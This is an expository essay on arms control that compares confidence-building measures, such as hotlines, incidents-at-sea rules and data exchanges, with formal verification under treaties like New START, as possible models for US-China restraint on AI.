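# Confidence-building measures and formal verification as routes to restraint between rivals

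## What restraint between rivals depends on

Confidence-building measures and formal verification are two ways rival states try to limit dangerous competition. With confidence-building measures, rivals talk, give notice of military activity and agree on how their forces will behave when they meet. Under formal verification, they accept limits on what they may have or do, and let each other check that they comply. Both practices developed around armies and nuclear weapons, largely during the Cold War. The United States and China now face a choice between the two, or some combination, for artificial intelligence (AI). Computer scientists also use "formal verification" to mean mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but here it means only checking whether states comply with an agreement.

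Confidence-building measures and formal verification both aim at restraint, which means that a state doesn't build, deploy or use something it could, because it expects its rival to hold back too. Nearly all the difficulty comes from that expectation, since a state decides its own conduct but has to guess at its rival's, and a wrong guess can leave it worse off than building the weapons would have. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

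### Why rivals miss a bargain both would like

In March 1903 a British army memorandum assessed a proposed railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints the passage and points out that it omits the case in which neither side builds.

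Jervis, a political scientist, set out the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who keeps faith. Applied to arms, the games differ only at the top of a state's ranking, where 1 is the best outcome and 4 the worst:

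| Outcome for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both states prefer mutual restraint, and each arms only because it fears that the other will. How confident a state must be in its rival before it holds back depends on how bad a mistake would be. As an illustration with invented values, mutual restraint is worth 4, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2 and holding back alone 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better once p exceeds two-thirds. If facing an armed rival unarmed were a catastrophe, worth −6 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to eight-ninths, even though neither side had become more aggressive.

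Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the problem. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

Restraint is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, a state does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so confidence in the rival doesn't help. Jervis notes that indefinite repetition changes the incentives, because a state that cheats today can lose its rival's cooperation from then on. But this prospect deters cheating only if the rival would detect it.

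Two governments often can't tell which of the two games they are in, and arming for defence makes it harder to tell. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the Admiralty intended. Even a correct judgement of a rival's intentions can become outdated, because leaders change their minds or lose office, and they cannot bind their successors.

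### One definition for both approaches

The usual definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Vaynman quotes it, the term covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. This definition doesn't require a treaty, or even fewer weapons. Michael Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Schelling and Halperin allowed for more of some weapons as well as fewer, and for tacit or unilateral steps as well as negotiated ones. They wanted rivals to work together against false alarms, for example through a hotline, and to reassure each other, for example through inspectors, that restraint on one side would meet restraint on the other.

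Some of their contemporaries defined arms control more narrowly. Robert Bowie's definition, which Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), covers agreements by which a group of powers regulates part of its armed strength, present or potential. It does not easily cover a telephone line between rivals or unwritten restraint.

Yet rivals can also show restraint without a written agreement. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, gives the nuclear test moratorium of the time as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing for some time without a formal agreement, detailed negotiations or any right of inspection. Each probably held off because it expected the other to resume if it did. Schelling counted this as arms control, though he admitted that nobody could rule out small, well-disguised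 tests. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961. Schelling also argued that the superpowers' shared interest in avoiding panic and misunderstanding "does not depend on trust and good faith". He suspected that openly admitting distrust might even help, because pretending to trust each other gets in the way of clear thinking.

An agreement does not prove restraint, though. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how states have long used negotiations to gain an advantage. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan, and Germany and Japan later cheated on their commitments.

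### Accident, cheating and breakout

States that try restraint face three dangers. The first is accident or misreading, as when a government mistakes a military exercise for an invasion or a radar fault for an attack. The second is cheating, in which a state secretly breaks a limit. The third is breakout, in which a state openly abandons a limit and tries to get ahead before its rival can respond.

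A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a hotline, notification or conduct rule, that reduces misreading and accidents without limiting what a state may possess. In a hypothetical case, two neighbours, Arden and Borva, agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each and open a hotline between their command posts. One night Arden's radar detects a rocket climbing out of Borva. Arden's duty officer calls Borva's, who explains that it is a weather rocket and gives its course. The course matches the radar track, and the alert ends. Borva also has 40 missiles above the limit in a railway tunnel. If Arden's officer asked about them, Borva's officer would deny that they exist, just as he would if the tunnel were empty. The hotline can resolve the alert because both governments want Arden to know the truth about the rocket, but it cannot verify the missile limit when Borva wants to hide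 a violation.

To guard against secret cheating, Arden needs evidence that doesn't rest on Borva's word. Monitoring means only collecting such evidence, with or without the other side's cooperation. Verification consists of agreed procedures for collecting evidence about compliance with a limit, and the judgement drawn from that evidence. Taking a satellite photograph of the tunnel mouth is monitoring, but somebody still has to decide whether the photograph shows a violation. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the same distinction between gathering information and judging compliance. A United Nations expert panel (2007) added that international bodies may do the checking, but that states keep the final responsibility for the judgement.

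States collect much of their information about a rival's compliance through national technical means and on-site inspections. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods for watching a rival without its help. UNIDIR admits that the phrase is partly a euphemism for everything an intelligence service can find out. Negotiators have tended to avoid defining these means because states use them for much besides checking treaties. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility under agreed rules of access. The rules matter because a visit that proves compliance can also expose military secrets.

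If Borva announces that it is abandoning the deal, neither a hotline nor an inspector can stop it. Inspections might have given Arden earlier warning by turning up a stock of engines or an idle production line. After the announcement, Arden's safety depends on how long Borva needs to build a decisive lead and how long Arden needs to respond. The United Nations panel wrote after one state had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. It suggested more study of what to do when a state misuses technology it received for peaceful purposes and then leaves a treaty, including whether verification could continue and how to deny the state its gains.

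Trust is the belief that a rival would keep to restraint even if it could cheat unseen, while assurance is the belief that a rival is keeping to restraint now, whatever its motives, because cheating would be seen and answered. Arden can therefore have assurance about Borva without trusting it at all. Inspections don't have to be perfect for this, since, as UNIDIR observes, a cheat can never be sure of escaping notice. But Borva does have to care about the consequences, because verification does very little to deter a government that is willing to be caught and bear the penalty.

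A state's uncertainty about its rival also comes in two kinds. Intention uncertainty is about what the rival wants or would do with an advantage, and capability uncertainty is about what it has or could soon have. Vaynman measures uncertainty about whether a rival would keep a deal by supposing that the rival is either strongly tempted to break it or hardly tempted. Uncertainty is greatest when the two are equally likely. A government that is 90 per cent sure of bad faith is pessimistic rather than very uncertain, and will behave differently from one that can't decide.

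Inspectors can count missiles but can't measure intentions, and multilateral verification mostly doesn't try to. It applies the same checks to every party, suspect or not, so UNIDIR describes its basis as "not intentions but capabilities". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, spends enormous resources checking countries even though only a tiny minority might ever cheat, because any of them with the right technology could. For AI, much of the uncertainty about capabilities concerns compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. Even with an exact count of a rival's chips, inspectors wouldn't know how it intends to use its models.

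### Cases on the border

Some agreements do not fit these definitions neatly. In 1986 the states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included both Cold War blocs, adopted the Stockholm Document. They promised 42 days' notice of military activities involving more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also gained the right to request inspections of exercises, on the ground or from the air, though no state had to accept more than three a year. By the test of possession, the document is a CBM, because it did not limit how many tanks a signatory could own. But the inspectors were checking compliance with a duty, and UNIDIR concedes that such inspections began to blur the line between CBMs and verification. The later Vienna Document kept the inspections and added more. Another Stockholm rule required two years' notice of manoeuvres by more than 75,000 troops. This rule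 restricted military activity, though not possession, because a state that complied could not hold a very large exercise at short notice.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it contains no agreed procedure for checking compliance. UNIDIR lists no provisions for settling disputes or enforcing the treaty either. The superpowers watched each other with their own instruments, but this monitoring fell short of full verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectorate. Such treaties are not necessarily badly made. The United Nations panel preferred agreements that states can verify effectively, but it accepted that states may still choose to go ahead by other means where they cannot.

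Confidence-building measures and formal verification are better understood as two ends of a range. Arrangements within it differ in what they limit, how binding they are and how much access each side gives the other. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, is at the formal verification end, opposite a hotline.

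| Arrangement | What it limits | How binding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing | A promise to keep the line open | None |
| Test moratorium, until 1961 | Nuclear tests | No written duty | None |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Large exercises without notice | Political commitment | Up to three inspections a year in each state |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Treaty | None |
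| INF Treaty, 1987 | A whole class of missiles | Treaty | On-site inspections, with resident monitors at missile plants |

Agreements with binding limits don't always provide access. The test ban firmly binds its parties but gives them no access to each other's sites, while the Stockholm agreement admitted foreign officers without limiting anyone's arsenal. Rivals who mainly fear that an exercise will be misread can get a good deal from access without any limit on arms. Those who fear a hidden stockpile also need the limit and some way to check the other side's claims.

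## Hotlines, incidents-at-sea rules and data exchanges

Many of the confidence-building measures now in use descend from arrangements that Washington and Moscow made after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The two governments had traded disarmament plans at the United Nations for years with little result. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) attributes their move to practical talks to the Cuban crisis and the stand-off over Berlin the year before. They set up a direct line within a year of the Cuban crisis, then agreed on rules for their navies in 1972 and a general duty to announce long-range missile launches in 1988.

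### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other largely through their embassies. A letter could take hours to send, decode and translate, while the ships it concerned kept moving. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link.

The Moscow–Washington hotline carried text rather than speech. Teleprinters exchanged messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated. This was slower than a telephone call, but it left an exact record and gave leaders time to think before answering. The two governments modernised the equipment in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

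Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. On the first morning the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote that Moscow would work for a ceasefire and hoped Washington would press Israel to accept one. He and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages before the fighting ended. Johnson sent probably the most useful one on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. Soviet crews nearby could see the launch but not the reason for it, so Johnson explained it to Kosygin. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, including military action, unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

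Other governments copied the idea. Alberque and colleagues list seventeen such lines, and China is a party to eight of them, but Beijing has a poor record of answering. China and the United States agreed on a presidential line in 1998. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to find a Chinese counterpart who would take their calls. China held the crew for eleven days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused.

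Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything before the party leadership has settled its position. Silence also puts pressure on the caller, and Beijing has sometimes cut off military contact on purpose, usually over Taiwan. Better equipment won't give officers more authority or stop Beijing from using silence as pressure.

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors of military operations since 1971, and the two offices normally talk every week. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Hotlines between nuclear-armed states exist for this sort of accident, but India didn't use its working line to warn Pakistan. It admitted the mistake publicly two days later. The line did help in May 2025, when both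 governments wanted to stop fighting after four days of air, missile and drone strikes, and the two directors agreed a ceasefire by telephone.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

A hotline is too slow for encounters on the open sea, where rival warships meet constantly, neither side can order the other to leave, and a captain may have only seconds to judge what an approaching bomber intends. In the 1950s most dangerous encounters happened in the air, as American planes flew along and sometimes inside Soviet borders to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died, according to McKinney's (2019) review of the book *Incidents at Sea*. The confrontations moved to sea in the 1960s as the Soviet fleet grew rapidly. Crews on both sides bumped ships, shone searchlights into bridges and aimed weapons in mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low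 passes at the carrier USS *Essex*, killing its whole crew.

Washington had already proposed talks that spring. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and two negotiating sessions of nine days each were enough, a speed that the encyclopaedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* puts down to the practical way naval staff went about it. On 25 May 1972 the American navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, usually shortened to INCSEA. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through its main rules:

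- Ships operating close together keep well clear of each other, and none manoeuvres so as to hinder the other side's formation.
- A ship on surveillance stays far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and does not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Ships and aircraft take special care around vessels that are launching or recovering aircraft.
- Neither side simulates attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launches objects towards passing ships or lights up their bridges.
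- Pilots do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

The ban on simulated attacks rules out the act most likely to make a captain fire. American rules of engagement oblige a commander to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and a commander who sees guns aimed at the bridge can't tell whether the gunner means to use them. Agreed signals help with more ordinary misunderstandings. *Incidents at Sea* (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) quotes a US Navy instruction that includes the code UY2 for "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises". The code ZL3 tells the other ship that its signal was received but not understood.

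The agreement sets no fixed distances of approach. Soviet negotiators wanted them, but the Americans refused, preferring general rules of good seamanship. The question was still open 45 years later, according to an article by the historian Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute, and in 2016 a former Russian admiral complained that the distances were missing. Moss thinks fixed limits may now make sense, since radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure and a specific number would leave less room for argument. The American objection is that other countries can use a fixed limit to push surveillance away. Pedrozo makes this argument about China, which he expects would first ask surveillance ships to keep a set distance and eventually ask them to leave.

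When a crew breaks the rules, the complaint goes through the naval attaché in the other side's capital rather than through diplomats. Once a year, delegations from the two navies meet, alternating between Moscow and Washington, to review the year's encounters. Both sides keep these talks private. The American staff had a stamp restricting the papers to US and Soviet eyes, according to a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promise to punish him, which the admiral probably would not have done in public.

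In *Trust Began with a Lie*, the naval historian Winkler (2016) describes how the first review began in Washington in May 1973. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its connection. When Admiral Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Vice Admiral Weinel told him, falsely, that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The meeting also led to a protocol against simulated attacks on non-military ships.

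### What the fall in incidents proves

Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from one hundred a year to forty. He cites a 2009 article in *China Security* by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, which is a secondary account written more than three decades later. Pedrozo doesn't define an incident, say who counted them or give the years being compared. The figures should therefore be treated as an estimate of uncertain origin.

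Even an accurate count showing fewer incidents would not establish that the agreement caused the drop. The agreement came out of the same summit that opened a general thaw between the superpowers, and the United States was pulling its forces out of Vietnam. Either the thaw or the withdrawal could have reduced the number of dangerous meetings even without the rules. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after a particularly bad stretch, when some improvement is likely anyway. Incidents may also have fallen because the two navies met less often, so a proper test would use both navies' logs to compare incidents per encounter before and after the agreement.

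Particular crises provide better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreement's channel, and their Pacific Fleet commander recalled that the Soviets stopped. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes navy secretary John Lehman as saying in 1983 that the Americans had also changed how their fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, after the Soviets raised it at a review. In both of these cases a complaint led to a specific change in behaviour, which is much harder to attribute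 to the general mood.

But nearly all of this testimony is American. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important figure on the US side and used virtually no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have assigned blame very differently.

The agreement also has gaps. It contains no rules for submarines operating against each other, at American insistence. It covers the high seas but not disputed coastal waters, and in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were challenging a Soviet claim that foreign warships needed permission to pass. The two governments settled the matter the next year at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Soviet Union publicly accepted the right of passage and, by McKinney's account, the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

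Compliance has slipped since. Russian Su-24s made repeated low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists further cases. But the review meetings continued. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) reports one in Moscow that July, and Alberque and colleagues, writing in May 2026, describe the agreement as still alive.

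### The dispute over an agreement with China

In 2007 Admiral Timothy Keating, about to take over the American Pacific Command, said the United States should negotiate an INCSEA with China. American policymakers have repeatedly rejected the idea. Pedrozo, a former navy lawyer who advised the Pentagon during talks with China in the 1990s, makes the fullest case against it, though parts of his case are now out of date. He argued that an agreement would make the Chinese navy look like an equal of the American one, which it was not, and noted that the United States had eleven aircraft carriers while China had none. China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States.

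His other objections have held up better. China and the United States disagree about what foreign military ships may do in an exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea reaching 200 nautical miles from a coast in which the coastal state controls fishing and minerals. Washington holds that they may operate and gather intelligence freely, while Beijing regards such surveillance as hostile and unlawful. The Soviet Union had a global navy and wanted the same freedom at sea as the Americans did, so both could agree on how to shadow a ship safely. Such a rule is much less useful to a government that thinks the ship has no right to be there.

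China also uses ships that a navy-to-navy agreement does not cover. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, south of Hainan. Two of them, both civilian cargo ships, tried to snag its towed sonar cable and then stopped directly in front of it. Pedrozo found that law-enforcement agencies outside the defence ministry carried out most of the interference between 2005 and 2009. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) treats this as a general problem, because coastguards and maritime militias are increasingly active and sometimes heavily armed but have had no place in the dialogue on naval risk.

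The United States and China already have most of INCSEA's provisions in other arrangements. A 1998 agreement set up regular consultations on maritime safety. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific navies adopted in 2014, sets out signals and discourages mock attacks. Later that year the two defence ministries signed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. But the 2014 code is not binding and does not cover coastguards. The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger U.S.-China naval mishaps* (2015) noted that the two sides sometimes read their protocols differently.

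So it is unclear what another agreement would add. The U.S. Naval Institute article on the American and Chinese accords suggests political weight and privacy. Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments, whereas the Chinese accords commit only the defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to suspend contacts. Each side also now tends to learn of the other's bad flying from social media, which makes a quiet admission of fault very unlikely.

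These repairs are sensible, but they assume that the dangerous flying is a mistake. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, judges that China harasses surveillance ships and planes to raise the costs and risks of sending them. If that's right, Beijing has little reason to follow a rule that would make surveillance safe. McKinney prefers a bargain on the Jackson Hole model, which would at least address what the two sides disagree about. China would openly accept certain rights of navigation, and the United States would quietly stop exercising them so provocatively.

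### Data exchanges and advance notices

Armies can also reduce surprise by routinely telling each other what they have and what they are about to do. The largest such scheme is the Vienna Document, which the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last revised in 2011. It grew out of the 1975 Helsinki and 1986 Stockholm documents.

Each December every state sends the others a list of its forces in Europe, with their units, locations, manpower and major weapons. States give the same notice of exercises as under the Stockholm rules, but now for any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and they invite observers to those with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Other states can send officers on an evaluation visit to a listed unit to compare what they find with the declared figures. They can also inspect an area where they suspect an exercise that should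 have been announced, though the Stockholm cap on inspections still applies. If a neighbour's troop movements look unusual, a state can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

Governments can easily avoid the Vienna Document's requirements. Exercises held without warning to the troops involved need no advance notice, and Russia has held very large ones. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the number that would have obliged them to invite observers, while several Western governments put the true figure far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the document to ask about the Russian forces on its border. Russia didn't answer within the required 48 hours, and invaded less than two weeks later. It stopped supplying its yearly data in 2023. Before the invasion, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had already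 noted that OSCE members had made little substantive progress in two decades of discussing an update.

Missile launch notices have lasted better. In the first minutes, a test missile looks the same on radar as the start of a nuclear attack, so advance notice gives the radar crew something to compare the track with. In 1971 the superpowers promised to announce launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. An agreement of May 1988 widened this to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The launching state gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow, and stays valid for four days in case of delays. The other side doesn't have to stand down, and a missile that strays from the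 announced path would cause just as much alarm as an unannounced one.

A launch notice also has to reach the crews monitoring radar. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the message never got to the radar crew.

That scare helped to inspire a more ambitious plan. In 2000 the two governments agreed to build a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, sharing data from their early-warning systems. A companion agreement extended notices to space launches and shorter-range missiles. Neither the centre nor the companion agreement ever came into operation. Talks stalled over funding, liability and tax, and Russia refused to go ahead while the United States pursued missile defence in Europe. Alberque and colleagues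 conclude that modest, clearly defined notices survive where broad and intrusive schemes fail, and the contrast between the 1988 agreement and the 2000 plans supports this. Under the 1988 agreement, each side sends only a few lines of text about an event that the other would detect anyway.

China has had a launch-notice agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted one with the United States, arguing that it would expose Chinese operations and help American intelligence. It did inform Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, which doesn't cover cruise missiles such as the one that landed near Mian Channu.

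The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention are much less reliable. To make up for the lack of inspectors, the convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange information, and in 1991 they expanded what they would share. Each government fills in forms on its high-security laboratories, biodefence programme, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and any past weapons work. No international body checks the answers. About two in five members sent a return in the late 2000s, and a little over half did in the early 2020s. The Soviet Union was an early participant, but it ran a huge secret weapons programme throughout those years. Russia acknowledged the programme in its return for 1992, after the Soviet collapse. The returns don't protect against a government that lies, though others can learn from them how an honest neighbour runs its laboratories, and they may draw attention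 to a country that files nothing.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | 57 OSCE states on paper | Formally in place, but without Russian data since 2023 |
| 1988 launch notices | United States and Russia | Working, with no reported disruption |
| Hague Code of Conduct (launch notices, since 2002) | 145 states, without China, Pakistan or North Korea | Working, with uneven compliance |
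| Biological Weapons Convention returns | A little over half of members in the early 2020s | Continuing, with no international check on their accuracy |

For the first time since 1972, the United States and Russia have no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, so almost no other measures now supplement the 1988 launch notices. Russia says it kept sending these notices after it stopped implementing New START, the last such treaty.

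### When a rival wants the risk

Critics of CBMs can argue from this record that the measures work when neither side wants trouble and break down when one does. SIPRI concedes much of this for naval agreements. The most serious risks at sea come from deliberate acts meant to send a message. No code of signals could have prevented the incident in November 2018, when Russian vessels rammed and fired on Ukrainian ships in the eastern Black Sea and captured them with their crews.

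India and China are the hardest case, because their agreement was detailed and had long looked successful. They have never settled their Himalayan border, and their armies face each other across what both call the Line of Actual Control. In 1996 they agreed that neither would open fire within two kilometres of the line. They also agreed to avoid exercises near it involving more than a division (about 15,000 troops), to give notice of any involving more than a brigade (about 5,000), and to keep combat aircraft ten kilometres away. For more than two decades nobody died in fighting along the line.

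But the two sides have never agreed where the line runs. By its own terms, some of the 1996 agreement's provisions depend on a common understanding of the line, and it provides for an exchange of maps. The two sides exchanged maps of the least contested sector, and then the process stalled. A patrol could therefore believe it was obeying the agreement while the other side saw an intrusion.

In the spring of 2020, China moved large forces up to the line in Ladakh. India said this violated the two countries' agreements. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed that both sides would step back. On the night of 15 June, by the Indian account, Indian soldiers went to check whether the Chinese had taken down a post in the Galwan valley as promised. The two sides fought for hours with stones and clubs, some studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged that four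 of its soldiers had died.

The agreement failed to stop one side from massing troops, but its rule against shooting worked better. Soldiers on both sides had access to firearms, and apparently nobody fired one that night. A gun battle between two nuclear-armed states would have been much worse. The restraint didn't last. India loosened its rules on the use of firearms, and by early September each side was accusing the other of firing the first shots on that border in 45 years. If the Indian account is right, the killing began over an attempt to check whether a promise had been kept, and the two armies had no agreed procedure for such checks.

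Defenders of CBMs reply that preventing accidents needs no goodwill, in line with Schelling's point that shared interests don't rest on good faith. Even a thoroughly hostile government may not want a war to start at a time it didn't choose because a pilot acted without orders. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating INCSEA eight times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow on schedule. The Americans declined the lavish entertainment and discussed the incidents. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, reports that the annual reviews were the only direct contact between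 the two militaries through the early 1980s.

The value of these measures depends on how often accidents cause wars. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, because leaders hold back when the stakes are high. If so, hotlines and naval rules guard against something unlikely, and the usual claims for them are too large. But leaders can hold back only if they understand what the other side is doing, and Johnson's message about the carrier aircraft gave Kosygin that understanding. The measures are also very cheap, so even a small reduction in the chance of a nuclear war would justify the cost of a teleprinter and an annual meeting. Avoiding collisions also protects crews, whether or not it prevents a war.

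The serious harm comes when a government relies on CBMs for something they can't do. Russia's silence in February 2022 at least gave Ukraine and its partners some warning beyond what their satellites already showed. A more careful aggressor would have answered within the 48 hours, described the build-up as an exercise and invited a few observers.

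## How arms agreements are verified

Like data exchanges, formal verification relies on declarations, but each side also collects evidence to check the other's. The steps usually come in the same order. The parties define what they are limiting, declare what they have and keep the declaration up to date. Each then watches the other with satellites and sends inspectors to a sample of the declared sites. If something looks wrong, they discuss it in a joint commission. Finally, each government judges whether the other has complied and decides how to respond.

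New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, included all of these steps. It is also a rare test of how much they add, because its inspections and data exchanges ended years before its limits did.

### From definition to response

From February 2018, New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. This third limit guarded against breakout, according to the official analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). A state with few spare launchers can't quickly deploy extra missiles from storage.

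Those numbers mean little until both sides agree what to count, and a government that wants to exploit a gap will look for it in the definitions. The treaty's protocol defines 90 terms. Each warhead on a deployed missile counts as one, but each bomber also counts as one, however many bombs it can carry. Each side could therefore keep hundreds of bomber weapons outside the total and still comply. Wording also caused disputes. The definition of a mobile launcher mentioned a "self-propelled device", and American critics objected that a railway car is not self-propelled. Defenders answered that a broader definition of missile launchers covered rail cars anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that neither country had missiles on trains at the time.

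Within 45 days of New START's entry into force in February 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged baseline databases listing the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Inspectors can't search the whole of Russia for missiles, but at a declared base they can read the number on a missile and check whether it is on that base's list. A missile that isn't on the list is evidence of a problem, even if the inspectors don't know how many missiles Russia has in total.

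A baseline soon goes out of date, so each side updated the whole database twice a year and sent notices in between as weapons moved or changed status. These notices went through the same Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that handle missile launch notices. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 19,852 notices under the treaty by 2020. The updates sometimes caused alarm. When Russia's declared warheads rose to 1,796 in September 2016, some American analysts suspected that it meant to leave the treaty. Others pointed out that the limits didn't apply until 2018 and that Russia was adding new missiles faster than it retired old ones. They turned out to be right, as Russia declared 1,444 warheads on the day of the deadline.

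Satellites and other national technical means provided most of the evidence. Both governments promised not to jam, blind or destroy each other's satellites, and not to hide weapons in ways that would impede verification. But the negotiators deliberately let each side keep some things hidden. Missile bases could keep their usual covers and shelters, and mobile launchers could move freely in the field, where they would be hard to destroy in a first strike. Satellites also can't count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

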